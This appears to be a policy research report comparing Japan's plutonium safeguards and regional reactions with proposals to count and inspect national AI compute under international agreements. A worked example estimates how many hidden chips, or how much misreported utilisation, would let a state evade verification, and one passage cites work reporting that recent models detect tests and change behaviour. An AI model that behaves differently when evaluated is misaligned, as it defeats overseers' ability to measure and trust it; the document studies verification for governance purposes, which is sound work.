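The new campaign began after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi angered China with remarks about Taiwan in November 2025 and her adviser said in December that Japan should have nuclear weapons. On 8 January 2026 the same arms control association and another Chinese think tank published a report on the nuclear ambitions of Japan's right wing, which Zhang Yunbi (2026) covered for China Daily. Dai Huaicheng, who later claimed that Japan could make thousands of warheads within a few dozen days, took part in the launch. He said the Japanese officials' statements were "not isolated or personal views", according to Asia News Network's *China accuses Japan of rising nuclear ambitions under its right-leaning government*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman voiced the same concerns.

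China then raised the issue at the NPT's review conference in New York. One of its diplomats promised there to "resolutely prevent Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons", as Jiji Press' *China Vows to Block Japan's N-Arms Possession at NPT Meeting* reported. China's demands are in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026). It wanted the conference to:

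- urge Japan to reaffirm the Three Non-Nuclear Principles and renounce nuclear submarines
- call for a timetable to correct the imbalance between Japan's supply of plutonium and its demand
- ask the IAEA to consider governments' "words and actions", and to inspect Japan more intensively and more often
- advise other countries to be cautious about nuclear energy cooperation with Japan

China took its plutonium figures from Japan's own published accounts and identified no missing material or secret site. China and Japan therefore agree on how much plutonium Japan has, but dispute what Japan might do with it. However, China's paper wrongly describes Japan as having an operational reprocessing plant and continuing to produce plutonium. Tokai had closed, and Rokkasho had not opened.

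China's stated fear rests on what Japanese politicians have said, so more inspections would do little to address it. The IAEA would risk its reputation for neutrality if it tried to judge whether those politicians meant what they said. The timetable would be more useful, because Japan would have to give up part of its latent capability to keep to it.

Japan replied mostly by citing its inspection record. Kitano (2026), in *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador KITANO Mitsuru*, called Japan a "model state" and said China's paper contained "numerous errors", but did not list them. In June, Kaifu (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, said he wondered where the call for more scrutiny came from, since the agency had again found all of Japan's nuclear material in peaceful activities. He added that one nuclear-armed state, meaning China, had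 stopped publishing its own plutonium figures in 2017.

This answered a charge of diversion well, but China was asking about the future. Kaifu also told the board that Japan had given "no specific consideration" to nuclear-powered submarines. By October, within four months of that statement, the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, had reportedly said several times that Japan should not rule them out. A neighbour reassured by Kaifu would have had to reconsider.

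Chinese defence officials repeatedly cited the total of 44.4 tonnes, each time in response to political developments. The June statement in China Military Online responded to proposals by Japan's ruling party on American extended deterrence and new submarines. In July Koizumi's call for a debate without taboos prompted another statement, in which a spokesman called Japan's nuclear ambition "a red line that should never be crossed", according to Xinhua. He also claimed, wrongly, that trying to change the non-nuclear principles violated the NPT. The principles are Japan's own policy, and the treaty does not require them.

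Commentators connected the plutonium to the plan to let American nuclear weapons into Japan. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu 2026), a column Xinhua published in November, argues that hosting the weapons would give Japan the experience and technical knowledge to build its own. This concern is reasonable for nuclear sharing but much less convincing for port calls by ships carrying the weapons.

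Chinese official statements and state media are good evidence of what China wants other governments to believe, but not of what Japan intends. They also make Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is. In *Nukes Won't Make Japan Safer*, Wang (2026), a professor at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, distinguishes capability from intent. He thinks Japan would have almost no trouble obtaining the material for weapons, but that its constitution and strong public opposition make it difficult for the right wing to get its way. He also rejects using nuclear weapons as diplomatic leverage, because he thinks it would only make tensions worse.

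In both campaigns, China's known actions over the plutonium were diplomatic. It protested to Japan, raised the issue at international meetings and asked other countries to limit their cooperation. China has also been expanding its nuclear forces, but it has other reasons for this, above all its rivalry with the United States. Albessard warns that China could justify its build-up after the fact by accusing Japan of a secret weapons programme.

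### South Korea's claim to equal treatment

South Korea has historical reasons to distrust Japan, which ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and the two countries still dispute a group of small islands. The words about national security that Japan added to its Atomic Energy Basic Act in 2012 aroused suspicion in South Korea as well. But South Korean governments have put more effort into seeking the right to reprocess spent fuel than into trying to take that right away from Japan.

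South Korea also needs American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, but it has never had a general permission like the one Japan received in 1988. Its researchers have worked on *pyroprocessing*, which treats spent fuel in molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements. They argued that this mixture was less suitable for weapons. American officials decided that pyroprocessing was still reprocessing, much as their predecessors had doubted the value of coprocessing at Tokai.

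The 2015 nuclear agreement between the United States and South Korea let South Korea carry out some early steps of pyroprocessing spent fuel, but left the later steps to further joint decisions. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process that would lead to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. This was a notable change in the US position, although the fact sheet did not itself permit either activity.

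South Korea can make almost the same case as Japan. It imports most of its energy, it has a large nuclear industry, and the pools at its power stations are filling with spent fuel. It has also accepted the same two kinds of IAEA agreement as Japan, so formal safeguards cannot explain why it has fewer rights.

Opponents of South Korean enrichment and reprocessing can point to the country's weapons programme in the 1970s, the undeclared experiments that came to light in 2004, and the 1991 declaration in which the two Koreas promised to have no reprocessing or enrichment plants. Supporters reply that North Korea broke that promise long ago. But if South Korea abandoned the declaration too, it would find it harder to insist that the North return to it. Japan's experience is another argument against reprocessing, since Japan has accumulated far more plutonium than its reactors can use.

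South Korea's demand for equal rights limits how strongly it can criticise Japan. If it argued that Japan's reprocessing was a cover for weapons, others could say the same about South Korea's plans. South Korea also needs Japan's cooperation against North Korea. In June 2026, officials from South Korea, Japan and the United States met in Tokyo and reaffirmed their commitment to removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula, according to CNA's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026).

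Inspections cannot resolve this complaint. Even if South Korea were certain that Japan would never build a bomb, it could still object that Japan has a right to reprocess spent fuel that South Korea lacks. The exception for Tokai has become a precedent, as President Carter's advisers feared, though the country invoking it is a close American ally. If South Korea started reprocessing, Japan and China would have another plutonium programme to worry about.

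### North Korea's propaganda

North Korean state media have long cited Japan's plutonium as proof that it wants nuclear weapons, but in 2026 their criticism focused on other things. In August Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and the sister of North Korea's leader, said her country would set up "additional military options" because of Japan's recent actions. The Japanese actions she listed, as reported in Xinhua's *DPRK says to set up additional military options due to Japan's moves* (2026), included cruise missile tests, new missile deployments and a planned unmanned submarine, but not plutonium.

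In October North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, described nuclear-powered submarines as a "stepping-stone" to nuclear weapons and warned that Japan might use one to launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack, according to Xinhua's *Japan's attempt to acquire nuclear-powered submarines aims at possession of nuclear weapons* (2026). This confuses how a submarine is powered with how it is armed, since a nuclear-powered submarine need not carry nuclear weapons. A month later KCNA called Japan's proposed exception to its non-nuclear principles a "cunning trick" to dismantle them gradually, according to Xinhua's *DPRK condemns Japan's proposed exception to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2026). Neither Xinhua report mentions plutonium.

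Kim's promise of new military options is the closest of these statements to an action, although she did not say what the options would be. She was complaining about missiles that could reach North Korea now, which are a more immediate danger to it than stored plutonium. North Korea also built its own nuclear weapons while Japan had none, and in June 2026 it called its nuclear status irreversible. Accusing Japan helps North Korea justify those weapons, and it would probably continue the accusations even if Japan got rid of all its plutonium.

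### Plutonium, inspections or politics

China's two campaigns allow a rough comparison of what might have caused them.

| | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's separated plutonium | 47.8 tonnes at the end of the year | 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025 |
| IAEA's yearly finding | All material in peaceful activities | All material in peaceful activities |
| Problems with the plutonium or accounts | 331 kg not yet returned, 640 kg left out of the figures | Nothing on this scale |
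| Political issues that China raised | Wartime history, calls in Japan for nuclear weapons | The non-nuclear principles, submarines, extended deterrence, the adviser's remark |

The size of Japan's plutonium stock does not seem to have driven China's criticism. Judging by size alone, China should have been somewhat calmer in 2026, but it submitted a paper devoted to Japan at a major treaty conference, and its defence ministry spoke of a real threat. The plutonium held inside Japan, which a Japanese government could most easily use, did rise by 15 per cent during 2025. But Lu's column, published three months after Japan reported the increase, mentioned only "large stockpiles" and gave no figure.

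Inspections explain even less, because the IAEA reached the same finding both times. Political disputes fit the timing best. The American reaction in 2014 supports this explanation, since the United States knew about the same plutonium and, as Japan's ally, was not alarmed.

Japan's plutonium still matters because a call for nuclear weapons is more alarming from an official whose country already has the material for a first arsenal. Japan could therefore reduce the criticism by holding less plutonium or by having its ministers speak more carefully, but its government did neither in 2026.

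Two campaigns are a small basis for generalising, and the 2014 complaints were partly about real problems that Japan then corrected. The timing also shows only when China chose to speak. Its military planners may have worried about the plutonium all along, and its diplomats may have waited until other countries were likely to listen.

### What would have happened without safeguards

Nobody can know how Japan's neighbours would have acted if it had refused inspections or kept its plutonium accounts secret. China might have built up its nuclear forces sooner, and South Korea might have been less willing to give up its weapons programme in the 1970s. But Japan might also have had much less plutonium. The United States would not have agreed to 30 years of reprocessing without IAEA safeguards, so accepting inspections also allowed Japan to build up the stock that China now criticises.

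The effect of safeguards is also difficult to separate from other things that might have reassured Japan's neighbours. For most of the period, Japan had its alliance with the United States and its non-nuclear pledges, and both would have influenced its neighbours even without inspections. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is Japan's acceptance of the Additional Protocol in 1999. China's criticism began soon afterwards, according to Albessard. But Japan's plutonium stock was growing and its relations with China were changing at the same time, so the timing does not show that the protocol made matters worse.

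The best sign that safeguards had some effect is that China, in its most detailed complaint of 2026, did not accuse Japan of diverting any plutonium. But China's own intelligence services may have concluded that Japan had diverted none, in which case China would not have made the accusation even without the IAEA. American intelligence estimates from the 1970s, now public, show what officials privately thought of Japan. Until comparable Chinese and Korean records are open, outsiders cannot tell how much of those governments' criticism reflected real fear, or how much greater the fear would have been without inspectors.

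## Can a country's AI capability be counted and inspected?

Even China uses Japan's published figures when it complains about Japan's plutonium, but no comparable figures exist for AI. Governments have not agreed on what to count, and no international agency has the right to visit a country's data centres and check. Researchers have proposed ways to count and check AI capability, many of them adapted from nuclear safeguards.

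### The parts of latent AI capability

A country has *latent AI capability* if it does not now build or run frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) for strategic ends, but could do so soon after deciding to. Like nuclear latency, this ability comes largely from ordinary civilian work. It depends on processing capacity, or *compute*, supplied by specialised chips called accelerators, and on the models the country already has. A trained model is a file of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

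| Part | What outsiders can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Who bought most of them, from sales records | Resold chips, and where the chips are now |
| Data centres | Where the large ones are, from satellite pictures | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Electricity | Which sites draw a large, steady load | Whether the load comes from AI |
| Skilled people | Roughly how many there are, from publications and jobs | What they work on in private |
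| Model weights | What released models can do | Unreleased models and extra copies |
| Know-how | Published methods | Methods that companies keep secret |

Outsiders know more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, though its search covered only large sites.

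Know-how is the hardest part to observe. A team can find a more efficient way to train models without a new building or new chips. Most proposals therefore count hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and engineers can measure computation in operations. These reasons apply less well to running a finished model, which can take far fewer chips than training it.

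### Is the declaration correct, and is it complete?

When a state declares its nuclear material, the IAEA asks whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted the agency's approach to large-scale AI. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- the state produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says
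- those models have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test
- the known data centres did no undeclared work
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules

A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever the checks were least likely to catch it. Even perfect inspection of declared data centres would therefore be of little use if a hidden one could go unnoticed, as Iraq's undeclared nuclear work showed.

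Verifiers could check the known data centres through *compute accounting*. Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips did and for how long. Verifiers would test parts of the record, add up the chip-hours they had confirmed, and compare the total with the most the chips could have supplied in that time. If too few chip-hours were unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run, the state could not have carried one out there. This works much like the material balance at a reprocessing plant, and measurement error limits it in the same way.

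### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that would give every advanced chip a unique number and record each change of owner. Auditors would visit data centres at random and compare the serial numbers of the chips there with the registry. This would show whether the chips a country bought were still where it said they were.

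A registry needs political agreement more than new technology, and the industry is concentrated enough to make one practical. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. By comparison, each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield. But a registry works best for chips that leave the factory after it begins, and hundreds of thousands of existing chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

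**Inspections of data centres.** Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres at once if governments let them in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Such an inspection confirms how many chips are in a building but not what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at *distributed training*, in which chips at several sites work on one model.

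**Satellite pictures.** Any government with satellites can look for data centres without the other country's permission. The method works well for sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, because a site that size needs unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They add that if a state were hiding its chips, nobody could fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

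**Power data.** A large data centre stands out in a utility's records because it draws electricity steadily day and night. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, so analysts would need other evidence to tell whether a site was training AI. Ansari rates power data as usable now for rough detection, but found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

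### Finding out what the chips are doing

**On-chip reporting.** An accelerator could keep a protected count of the operations it performs and send the total to a verifier. In principle, this would give the most direct evidence of how much training a country had done. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years to get it into enough data centres, a total of five and a half to eight years.

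A separate device attached to existing chips might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. It would compare the contents of a chip's memory with what the operator had declared, and its casing would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.

A verifier could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating samples of it. Developers normally save copies of a model as training proceeds. The verifier could take one of these copies, repeat a short stretch of the training with the declared data and code, and check that the result matched the next copy. If several randomly chosen stretches matched, the verifier could be fairly confident that the developer had used the chips for the declared run.

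The method is not ready for use between rivals. The verifier would have to handle valuable weights and code, so the two sides would need a data centre that both trusted to keep them secret. No such data centre exists yet. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for data and code that a developer has designed to fool the check.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's declared work against what it really did. The verifier would record the time and a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving it. If the verifier later asked about a period, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The paper does not address the problem of undeclared chips.

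**Whistleblowers.** Staff could report any of the four kinds of violation, including a hidden data centre. A programme to encourage and protect whistleblowers needs no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider it one of the methods closest to ready. They are less sure how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A large training run needs many engineers, builders and suppliers, but a few trusted people could run a stolen model in secret. A government could also threaten anyone who talked.

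For now, verifiers could count the chips at declared sites and find most large undeclared sites. Proving what those chips had computed would be much harder. Ansari likewise finds that, of 20 hardware methods, the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. These figures are invented.

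100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

The state wants to train a model using 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of that size.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Now suppose the state has declared only 95 per cent of its chips. The 5,000 hidden chips have a twentieth of the total capacity, so the same run would take about 579 days on them. During that time, inspectors would have many chances to find the site, and employees would have many chances to report it. But if training methods became three times as efficient, the hidden chips could produce an equally capable model in about 193 days.

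A threefold gain would take only about a year at recent rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three rough estimates, ranging from a little under threefold to fourfold a year. They measure how much less compute developers need for the same result, which Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* calls the compute efficiency gain.

The 5,000 chips would draw about 5 MW, half the level at which satellite pictures become reliable. To finish in 90 days with today's methods, the state would have to hide about 32,000 chips, which would be much harder. After the threefold gain it would need about 11,000, and it could divide them among several small sites if distributed training worked well enough.

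The state could also declare every chip and hide the run inside its normal work. In a year, the 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, so a run of 10^26 would use 8 per cent of that. If the operator claimed to achieve 40 per cent of full speed but achieved 43.2 per cent, the difference over a year would be enough for the whole run. Verifiers would therefore need to know the true rate to within about three percentage points. Baker and colleagues list estimating that rate for a given task as an unsolved problem.

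Even so, compute accounting starts with an advantage over plutonium accounting. At Rokkasho, one significant quantity is only 0.1 per cent of the plutonium that would pass through each year at full capacity. A forbidden run in this example is 8 per cent of the year's compute, so verifiers can tolerate larger errors. If methods became three times as efficient every year, that share would fall to 2.6 per cent after one year and about 0.1 per cent after four. Compute accounting would then need a precision that plutonium accounting at Rokkasho cannot achieve.

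The largest risk to warning time may be a state openly using all its declared chips for the forbidden run, which would then take a month. A yearly inventory would be far too slow, and even monthly checks might give other governments little time to respond.

### Why AI has no stable significant quantity

The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as its yardstick for decades because the amount needed for a bomb changes little. Proposals for AI agreements differ even on the initial figure. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found four that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The highest limit was a thousand times the lowest, so the 5,000 hidden chips in the example would take a thousand times as long to reach it.

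| Training banned above | Proposals | Time with today's methods | Time after a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 1 | 6 days | 2 days |
| 10^25 operations | 1 | 58 days | 19 days |
| 10^27 operations | 2 | 16 years | 5 years |

A low limit would catch more of the dangerous models, but verifiers would have to find much smaller groups of chips. A high limit would be easier to enforce but would become less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute.

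Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest how quickly a limit can become outdated. They show *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and usually largest stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data, which covered 13 models tested on OpenAI's own computer code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

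A limit on training compute is only a proxy for a limit on what models can do. A regulator that set one in 2025, assuming the old trend would continue, would have been wrong within months. The curve does not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute, and a compute limit would restrain only the gains from compute.

The faster fall may not last. gw (2026) argues in a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, and would make the seven-fold figure a poor guide to 2027. But it would still be a problem for a fixed limit, since a developer can apparently fall behind the trend for years and then catch up in a few months.

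Some researchers would set limits on loss instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to pass a given level of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" because so much progress comes from efficiency.

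Loss also misses progress made through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If governments limited loss alone, developers would have a reason to work harder on reinforcement learning. Verifiers would also need a common test, because outsiders cannot repeat a measurement made on OpenAI's private code.

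Similarly, a registry could count chips exactly and still give a poor idea of how much work they could do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold.

An AI agreement becomes harder to keep over time even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their stock of chips continues to grow. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier if it broke the agreement. After two years of full compliance, it would need 5.74 months because it would have more chips. Stored plutonium, by contrast, does not become more useful every year. The model's figures depend on assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months.

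### Copies, users and rented chips

A material balance works for plutonium because what leaves one place must arrive in another. Model weights can be copied, so if someone puts a copy on a foreign server, the original is still there and nothing is missing from the inventory. Inspectors can watch the exits from a data centre, but once a copy has left, they cannot establish how many others exist.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest securing the weights inside a few closely monitored data centres. Companies would have to improve their security first. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A country that stole a model would also get part of the benefit of a training run without using any of the compute that inspectors count.

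Chips can also be repurposed quickly. Gan notes that the same accelerators serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. In Gan's scenario for full-speed development, 50 per cent of compute goes to building stronger models, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. A government could take over the customers' share without moving any chips, whereas plutonium stored as powder or fuel has to be converted before it can be used in a weapon.

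Engineers may be able to slow this change. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between them. Each group could still run a model that answers text questions, but training a large model across the groups would be inefficient. Inspectors would need to confirm that nobody had restored the fast connections, but would not need to see any code. The arrangement would be less useful against training methods that need little communication.

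A state can also rent chips in another country. Japan could not use the plutonium it held in Europe without a conspicuous shipment, but a government can use rented foreign chips from its own offices. An inventory of the chips on its territory would then understate its capability, while the country hosting the data centre might appear more capable than it was.

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now and customer identity checks as feasible soon. But each company sees only its own sales, so a customer could divide a large job among several companies or countries. To check a declaration properly, verifiers would need to combine the companies' records and know who was behind each account.

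### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Many scholars and practitioners have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield's version would monitor AI, promote research and share the technology's benefits. Countries without approved regulations could not import the most advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a "vital role model" because it combines inspections, cameras, samples, satellite images and accounting records, so that one method can catch what another misses.

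Critics think AI and nuclear technology differ too much for the analogy to hold. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and summarises the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

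Belfield's main answer is that inspectors would watch the hardware, because frontier training needs expensive, visible data centres and only five to ten companies could afford it. This is a good answer for the largest training runs, but Belfield says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for such sites. Efficiency gains of about threefold a year have made this caveat more important, although the leading developers still build ever larger data centres.

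The objection that AI has too many uses is less convincing. Uranium also has many uses, and safeguards in Japan manage to cover all its small users. An AI agency could ignore small AI users altogether. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it might miss a dangerous model running on a small number of chips.

Even with full access to a model, inspectors might not learn what it could do. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and argues that access to their weights and training records does not solve the problem. Nuclear inspectors do not face this difficulty when they analyse a plutonium sample, which cannot detect a test and respond to it. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification.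 Inspectors could prove that a state had tested the right model by the agreed method, but the accuracy of their finding would still depend on how well the test measured the model's capability.

Supporters and critics also draw different lessons from the IAEA's record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Iran and North Korea as successes, because the agency found undeclared work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's accounts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that enforcing an agreement remains difficult when governments are in conflict. North Korea's case supports both points, since the IAEA detected the discrepancies but the country still built nuclear weapons. An AI agency could warn other governments, but they would have to decide how to respond. The paper therefore calls for any proposal to specify what inspectors would certify, what would lead them to look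 more closely, and how the response would escalate if a state did not cooperate.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison more modestly, arguing that even where a nuclear method would fail for AI, it is useful to find out why. Ansari's choice of security standard is a good example of a lesson that does apply to AI. An IAEA seal cannot keep a determined government out of a container, but it shows whether someone has opened it. AI hardware could likewise be designed to show tampering, which is much easier than making a chip that no state could tamper with.

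The need for secrecy may be the hardest objection to answer. Gan cites research arguing that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country's security. An inspector who can confirm which models a data centre has trained may also learn how to train them. The Additional Protocol deals with a similar danger through managed access, and several AI methods are meant to give a verifier the answer without revealing the code or weights, but most of these still need years of development. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors see more, so until the technology is ready, a state that wants to prove more about its AI will have to give up some of its secrecy.

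## Disclosures that could make allied AI programmes less threatening

Japan opened its plutonium plants to inspectors even though nobody could measure the plutonium precisely enough to rule out the loss of one bomb's worth. American allies building AI capacity could likewise start reassuring others before engineers perfect ways to check what chips compute. They could publish a yearly account of their compute, state the purpose of large clusters and training runs, accept outside inspectors, agree to conditions on American chips, and set public limits on military and autonomous uses.

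### What five allies are building

Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Canada all want AI capacity of their own, but they start far behind the United States and China. According to 2025 Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries together had the remaining tenth.

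| Country | Announced plan | Date | An AI developer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | November 2024 | Sakana AI |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia accelerators for the government and large companies | October 2025 | Naver |
| Britain | Twentyfold growth in public AI compute by 2030 | January 2025 | Google DeepMind (American-owned) |
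| France | €109 billion of investment, mostly private | February 2025 | Mistral AI |
| Canada | Up to C$2 billion for domestic compute | December 2024 | Cohere |

Most of these plans cover several years of spending, so they are better evidence of ambition than of how many chips are running. They still differ greatly in scale. If South Korea could run 260,000 chips as fast as an H100 in one cluster at 40 per cent of full speed, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 11 days. In practice several owners will spread the chips over many buildings. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of roughly that speed and would need about a year and a half for the same run.

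China would probably worry more about these programmes combining with the American one than about any one of them alone. Belfield has proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, which he thinks would be safer and less adversarial than leaving it to large companies or rival national projects. A Chinese military planner could see such a partnership as putting allied compute under American command. China might also fear that an ally would use its models for cyberattacks or to direct drones and missiles.

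The US government has more reason to worry about leaks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Justice Department has since broken up the network. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, almost as many as Isambard-AI has. Thieves could also steal an ally's model, or the ally could publish the weights of a model that American officials would rather keep from China.

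### What governments and companies have already promised

The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started as G7 chair in 2023, produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a reporting framework in which these developers describe how they apply the code. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 25 reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026, after the OECD had simplified the form. The reports cover seven subjects, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management. Reporting is voluntary, each organisation describes its own practices, and none of the seven subjects is how much compute a country has.

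The EU's binding AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. France is the only one of the five countries in the EU, but foreign companies that offer models in the EU have the same duties. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the questions in the Hiroshima framework cover matters also covered by the EU rules. It also notes that the Hiroshima reports, unlike the EU regime, are voluntary and public. A suspicious government can therefore read these voluntary reports, but not most of what companies must tell EU regulators. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, which is the AI a rival would most want to know about.

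All five countries belong to an international network of government AI safety institutes, which test models and compare their methods. The network has no right to enter a data centre. Ansari finds that Britain's institute tests models before release only if the developer agrees, and that the EU, British and former American rules all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

The newest commitment is the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also promise to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training. Other promises are weaker, such as developers' pledge to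 support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing reports of serious incidents. The declaration contains no promise about military uses or the size of national programmes.

It is not entirely clear which states signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six, including France and Canada, and says the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine. South Korea is on neither list. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Japan had not signed, but this probably reflects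 the earlier list. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both call for urgent results in "verification", a word missing from the Canadian text.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair because the text sets no common limit on risk that a signatory could break.

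### Where the five measures come from

Researchers have proposed versions of most of these measures, but usually as rules between a company and its own government. The parts meant to reassure other countries are mostly inferred from Japan's nuclear experience.

| Measure | Japanese nuclear counterpart | Published proposal | Inferred from Japan's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute balance | Plutonium accounts | Chip registries and usage reports (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Belfield) | Publishing a national total |
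| Stated purposes | Plans for using plutonium | Notice to the government before a large training run (Belfield) | Publishing the purpose and later the result |
| Outside inspection | Visits under the Additional Protocol | Data centre audits and verification trials (Belfield, Baker and colleagues) | Starting with public supercomputers |
| Conditions on US chips | American consent rights over fuel | Chip imports only for states with approved rules (Belfield) | Short permissions, equal terms for allies |
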